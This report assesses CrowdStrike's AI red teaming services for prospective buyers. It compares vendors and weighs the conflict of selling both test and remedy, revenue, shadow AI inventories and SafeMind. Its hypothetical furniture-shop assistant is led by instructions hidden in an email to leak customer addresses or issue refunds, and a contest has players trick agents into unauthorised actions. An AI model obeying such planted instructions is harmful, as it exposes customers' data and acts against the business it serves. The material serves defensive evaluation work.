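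Other providers also use threat intelligence. Mandiant offers attacks drawn from Google's threat intelligence, and LevelBlue selects attacker profiles to suit the client's industry. CrowdStrike may have better intelligence than either, but a buyer can't tell from what the companies publish. Its intelligence is a reasonable point in CrowdStrike's favour for an adversary emulation, but experience with similar applications should count for more in a penetration test.

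### Selling both the test and the remedy

CrowdStrike earns money from the test and may earn more by selling software to guard against the weaknesses it finds. It launched the service alongside Falcon products and now offers AI red teaming on the web page for Falcon Guardian, its runtime protection software. If the consultants got the furniture shop's assistant to leak addresses, the shop could have a developer restrict the lookup tool, or it could buy CrowdStrike software that watches for suspicious requests.

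The usual reply is that using one supplier can speed up repairs, which is a fair argument about gaps in detection. If the testers show that the shop's monitoring missed an attack, CrowdStrike's product staff could write a detection rule for it, and a shop that already uses Falcon wouldn't need a new contract. The argument is weak when the fault is in the shop's own code, because the shop's developers have to fix that no matter who finds it.

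A testing firm's incentive to sell its own products doesn't prove that its advice is bad. Google also sells security products, yet most of the recommendations in the banking case call for changes to the application. Only the advice on central monitoring clearly points towards something Google sells. A client can protect itself by asking the testers to mark every recommendation that involves buying their employer's products, and to give an alternative that doesn't.

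Acquisitions have made the conflict more common. CrowdStrike (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would buy Pangea, an AI-security company, to enter what it calls AI detection and response. With Dreadnode, it will also own an automated test whose results could lead customers to its protective software. News broke on 23 November 2026 that CrowdStrike had agreed to buy the network-security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion. Eddy and Walker (2026), in *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market*, call this the biggest cybersecurity acquisition on record. Google, which owns Mandiant, also has more to sell since it bought the cloud-security company Wiz for $32 billion, the previous record.

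Smaller deals follow the same trend. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of 2026. In August, the software company Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI to add security and governance to its platform (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

LevelBlue is in a similar position to CrowdStrike because it sells round-the-clock security management and has a partnership with SentinelOne, which makes protective software. NetSPI and Synack concentrate on testing, so they have less reason to recommend a particular product, but they do have a reason to recommend more testing, preferably by people. At the time of their merger, Synack's chief executive, Jay Kaplan, argued that experts using AI find the flaws that lead to real breaches, while autonomous tools merely find exploits (Lagonsin,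 2026, *NetSPI & Synack merge to create USD $200m cyber group*). Kaplan may be right, but the new company has invested heavily in that approach.

### Questions outside these services

AI laboratories and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute use "red teaming" to mean a different kind of work. They test frontier models, the most capable ones, to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or would deceive the people overseeing it. CSET notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include red teaming in their safety policies, but that practices vary widely and few standards exist.

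These tests and the commercial ones can't replace each other. The furniture shop could connect a carefully tested model to a badly designed database tool and still leak its customers' addresses. It could also secure every tool without learning anything about the model's dangerous capabilities. Most companies rent their model and depend on its developer to test for those capabilities.

Commercial security tests also tend to assume an attacker, so they can miss harm to people who use an application honestly. Doctor, Herring and Gorman, writing for the AI company Scale AI about a pharmaceutical company's health chatbot, argue that developers usually check whether a chatbot answers expected questions accurately, and that these checks don't systematically reveal harmful behaviour under real conditions, whether the user is hostile or innocent. For example, the furniture shop's assistant might promise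 an honest customer a refund they aren't entitled to.

Synack also checks chatbots for bias, accuracy and tone. CrowdStrike's red team documents focus on adversaries, so a client that wants such checks now may want to commission them separately. CrowdStrike is buying another company, Fiddler, that traces agents' decisions and flags made-up answers. Otto cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that put Fiddler's price at $400 million, compared with $95 million for Dreadnode.

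### What to ask before buying

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is a guide to choosing consultants and automated tools, with separate criteria for simple chatbots and for agents. According to Help Net Security's account of the guide, good signs include custom tests that produce new findings and human checks on the most serious results. Bad signs include a stock library of jailbreaks presented as original work and a claim of complete coverage. CrowdStrike's launch promise of "comprehensive protection" comes close to a claim of complete coverage.

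usd (2026), a German testing company, objects that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and neglects the websites, interfaces and permissions around the model. It also points out that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. usd sells the human-led tests it recommends, but Mandiant's banking case supports it on both points.

Taking the guide and that criticism together, a buyer could put these questions to CrowdStrike or any of its rivals:

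- Will you test long conversations, and check whether an instruction planted in one session affects the next?
- Will you attack the tools and the software around the model, or only judge its replies?
- Can you show us an original finding from a comparable system, with the client's details removed?
- Who confirms a serious finding, and will your logs let our developers replay the attack?
- How do you calculate severity, and how often did each successful attack work?
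- How will you stop a test from causing a real payment or deletion?
- How long will you keep our prompts and data, and will any outside model provider receive them?

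## How the market responded and what CrowdStrike added

Buyers who want more than CrowdStrike's own description can find press coverage, customer accounts, analyst assessments and revenue figures for the company as a whole, but very little of this material concerns AI red teaming.

### Press coverage

The trade press mostly repeated the launch announcement. IT Brief Australia's *CrowdStrike launches AI Red Team for AI security threats* paraphrases it and quotes only Tom Etheridge, who runs CrowdStrike's services. The article includes no views from customers, outside testers or critics. It also repeats the claim about model tampering and data poisoning without comment, though that claim goes beyond the work CrowdStrike lists.

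CRN India published CrowdStrike's sentences with British spelling. Digital Terminal's *CrowdStrike Launches AI Red Team Services for Advanced Threat Defense* has the same sentences, with "world-class" misspelled as "word-class". When CrowdStrike announced two more AI services in August 2025, Verdict also followed the company's text closely and quoted Etheridge again.

The coverage shows that editors thought the service was worth mentioning. It doesn't independently support CrowdStrike's claims, even though the same sentences appear on several sites.

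### Customers' accounts

In February, CrowdStrike (2026) published three customers' accounts of securing AI, all of which describe Falcon software. WEX, which runs a commerce platform used mainly by vehicle fleets, checks its AI systems for vulnerabilities and misconfigurations before release. Med Center Health, a hospital group, tracks sensitive data that leaves approved applications. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, checks its cloud systems against its own policies. None of the accounts mentions hiring consultants to attack an AI application.

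The accounts are also weak evidence about the software. CrowdStrike reports that WEX's AI claims platform processes data in under two minutes with 97% accuracy, but those figures measure claims handling, not resistance to attack. Med Center Health was still only simulating blocks on data transfers, so it could not yet show that the software had stopped a leak.

CrowdStrike's AI services page doesn't name any red team clients either. Few companies want to announce that outsiders broke into their chatbot, so the omission is understandable, but NetSPI did persuade one customer to speak publicly about its tests. A buyer could reasonably ask CrowdStrike for a private reference.

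### Analysts' judgments

In *CrowdStrike Deepens Agentic SOC Strategy Across Partners, Services, and Devices*, Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, assesses CrowdStrike's tools for building security agents and its partnerships with IBM and Intel. Montenegro argues that revenue will depend less on announcements than on whether large companies deploy and pay for these products. Futurum discloses that it does or has done research or advisory work with companies mentioned in the note.

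Montenegro doesn't discuss the red team service. The same standard would suit the service well, but applying it requires knowing the number of engagements, which CrowdStrike hasn't published.

Other praise is even less related to AI Red Team Services. *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (Villamil, 2026) reports that the analyst Dave Vellante called the company's September 2026 keynote the strongest in five years of covering the event. The keynote introduced SafeMind, a set of AI models for attacking and defending networks.

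### Revenue

CrowdStrike's revenue from professional services was $65.5 million in the quarter to October 2025, up 38.1% from a year earlier, according to Finviz's *CrowdStrike Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Increase Y/Y*. This was 5.3% of the company's total revenue. If AI red teaming made up a tenth of professional services revenue, it would have been about 0.5% of the total, too little to notice in the headline results.

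More recent figures give only a rough idea of growth. For the quarter to July 2026, 01net lists total revenue of $1.47 billion and subscription revenue of $1.40 billion, which leaves about $70 million for services. The figures in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026) leave about $80 million for the quarter to October. Rounding could put each remainder off by up to $10 million, so services revenue rose by between 7% and 37% in the year to October 2026.

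None of these figures separates AI testing from the other consulting work. CrowdStrike's consultants also investigate break-ins and help customers set up Falcon, and a rise in either could explain the growth.

The clearest sign of demand for AI security is in software sales. CrowdStrike chief executive George Kurtz, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., said that Falcon Guardian, the company's runtime protection product, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) within its first year. Companies will evidently pay to protect AI agents. But they might buy that protection after a red team test or instead of one, so these sales could mean either more or less demand for testers.

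CrowdStrike's share price is no guide to how the market responded to the red team services, because investors on 23 November were reacting to a huge acquisition and the results of the whole company. Walsh (2026), in *Crwd rallies on $43.9 billion Zscaler deal, Q3 beats*, described a rally that day, while 24/7 Wall St. showed the shares down 0.85% since Kurtz's remarks that morning.

### The services around the red team

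CrowdStrike has since added several offerings with similar names and different purposes.

| Offering | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Red Team Services | November 2024 | Consultants attack the client's AI applications |
| AI Systems Security Assessment | August 2025 | Consultants find where the client uses AI, review its settings and governance, and test selected applications |
| AI for SecOps Readiness | August 2025 | Consultants plan how the client's security team can use AI |
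| Shadow AI Visibility Service | 2026 | Consultants use Falcon to list the AI in use, approved or not |
| Falcon Guardian | General release September 2026 | Software watches AI agents while they run |
| SafeMind | September 2026 | AI models attack and defend a simulated copy of the client's systems |

The AI Systems Security Assessment is the closest to red teaming, and CrowdStrike says it built the assessment on the earlier service. The assessment is broader because it also covers governance. At the furniture shop, a red team might show that an email can trigger a refund. The assessment should also establish who approved the refund tool and whether the shop has other AI systems with similar powers.

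The assessment and the red team service overlap in testing. CrowdStrike says the assessment includes threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), tests of model security and a search for attack paths in some of the client's own applications. The published description of the red team service doesn't mention threat modelling. A buyer considering both can avoid paying twice for the same work by asking which tests each one includes.

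In AI for SecOps Readiness, consultants review a security team's staff, tools and working methods, choose tasks that AI could help with, and advise on whether to build or buy the AI tools. The furniture shop might learn that AI could sort its security alerts, but it would not learn whether its customer-service assistant leaks addresses.

Red teaming seems to have become less prominent as CrowdStrike has added services. In its post on the Shadow AI Visibility Service, CrowdStrike directs clients who want to go further to the assessment, not to the red team. The site menu on its *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)* page, last updated in October 2026, lists the shadow AI service and another that uses AI to scan for vulnerabilities, but has no separate entry for red teaming.

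CrowdStrike does not appear to have announced any change to its AI red team service between October and early December 2026. It still lists the service on its main AI services page, and the data sheet's new title does not mean the service is new.

### Counting AI agents before testing them

Shadow AI means AI tools that people in an organisation use without the security team's knowledge or approval. An employee might install an agent on a laptop, or a software supplier might add an AI assistant to a product the company approved years ago. Filters that block chatbot websites won't catch either, and CrowdStrike reports that they often gave its clients a false sense of control.

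The company gives two examples from its consulting work. One client had listed 150 AI agents, but CrowdStrike found more than 500. Another had approved no agent development, but CrowdStrike found more than 70 active agents.

A company should inventory its agents before starting a testing programme, because consultants attack only the systems their client puts in scope, and a client can't include an agent it doesn't know about. If the first client had tested all 150 agents on its list, it would have covered at most 30% of those CrowdStrike found. The furniture shop could pay for an excellent test of its assistant and still miss an unapproved agent that someone in marketing has connected to the same customer database.

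The inventory also helps a client decide what to test. Few companies would pay consultants to attack 500 agents one by one. A client could instead remove the agents nobody needs, rank the rest by the data they can read and the actions they can take, and test the few that could do serious damage. Urgent tests need not wait for the full list. The furniture shop already knows that its assistant can issue refunds, so it could have that tested now.

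Falcon can find AI only on the devices, cloud systems and online services from which it collects data, so it might miss an agent on a contractor's own laptop. The service also gathers prompts and replies, which may contain passwords or customers' details. A client should agree beforehand on who may read them and when CrowdStrike will delete them.

CrowdStrike calls such gaps the norm for organisations of every size, industry and region, and says its consultants have yet to meet a client with an accurate inventory. That may well be true, but a list that omits even one browser extension is inaccurate. The gaps in the two examples are much larger, but CrowdStrike chose those examples and doesn't say how many clients it examined. Companies that hire consultants to look for AI may also have more reason than most to suspect a problem.

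CrowdStrike's counting method could also matter. If a client lists each type of agent once and the consultants count every copy on every laptop, the two totals will differ even when the client has missed nothing. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need a random sample of companies and a single definition of an agent, and they would have to publish every result, including the unremarkable ones.

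CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents now trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. A lead is suspicious activity that the company's threat hunters may investigate, not a confirmed attack, so the figure doesn't show how many agents do harm.

### Runtime protection and a public contest

*AI detection and response emerges as a security category* (Villamil, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike made Falcon Guardian, which grew out of the Pangea purchase, generally available at its September conference. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, told the outlet that AI detection and response (AIDR) covers prompts, models and harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task).

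Runtime protection keeps working after the consultants leave. At the furniture shop, it might detect that the assistant had read one email and then requested a hundred customers' orders. It would be less likely to detect a single fraudulent €80 refund that looked like the other refunds.

A red team can also test the protection software. The shop should ask for one round of attacks with the software off and another with it on. If the testers ran only the second round, the software might block their attacks, and the shop wouldn't learn that the lookup tool can read every customer's record until somebody got past the software.

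In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a public prompt-injection contest with Amazon Web Services, to run from 31 August to 29 September. The prizes totalled $100,000, with $70,000 reserved for the last of three stages. Players had to trick a fictional organisation's AI agents into revealing information or taking unauthorised actions.

Such a game can teach defenders how these attacks work, but it tests the organiser's puzzles, not a client's application. Players also lost points for each token (a small piece of text) in their prompts, which rewarded short, well-aimed prompts, whereas a criminal trying to steal a customer database would have little reason to keep prompts short.

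### SafeMind

CrowdStrike (2026) introduced SafeMind on 1 September with an attack model, Red Tempest, and a defense model, Blue Solano, both built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. In Villamil's account of the keynote, Red Tempest looks for ways into a simulated copy (a "digital twin") of a customer's environment, Blue Solano repairs what Red Tempest finds, and the cycle repeats until no attack paths remain.

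SiliconANGLE, which published that account, calls this autonomous red teaming. Unlike the consulting service, it uses AI to carry out the attacks and targets the customer's wider systems. At the furniture shop, for example, SafeMind might discover that a thief who takes over a warehouse laptop can reach the customer database, while the consultants would test whether the assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email.

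A simulated copy could include the assistant, but CrowdStrike doesn't describe using SafeMind to test AI applications. The company trained the models on data from Falcon's sensors, its threat intelligence and fifteen years of incident response. Most of that experience presumably comes from intrusions into ordinary networks.

CrowdStrike says SafeMind detects 29% more than leading general-purpose and open models, completes repairs six times faster and cuts the cost of both by 99%. The company didn't name the competing models or describe the tests in its announcement, so a buyer can't judge whether the comparison was fair. CrowdStrike had not announced a price or a general release date, according to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI*.

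Even if the models perform as CrowdStrike reports, the end of the cycle would mean only that Red Tempest could find no more attack paths in the simulation. The simulation may leave out systems that a real attacker could use.
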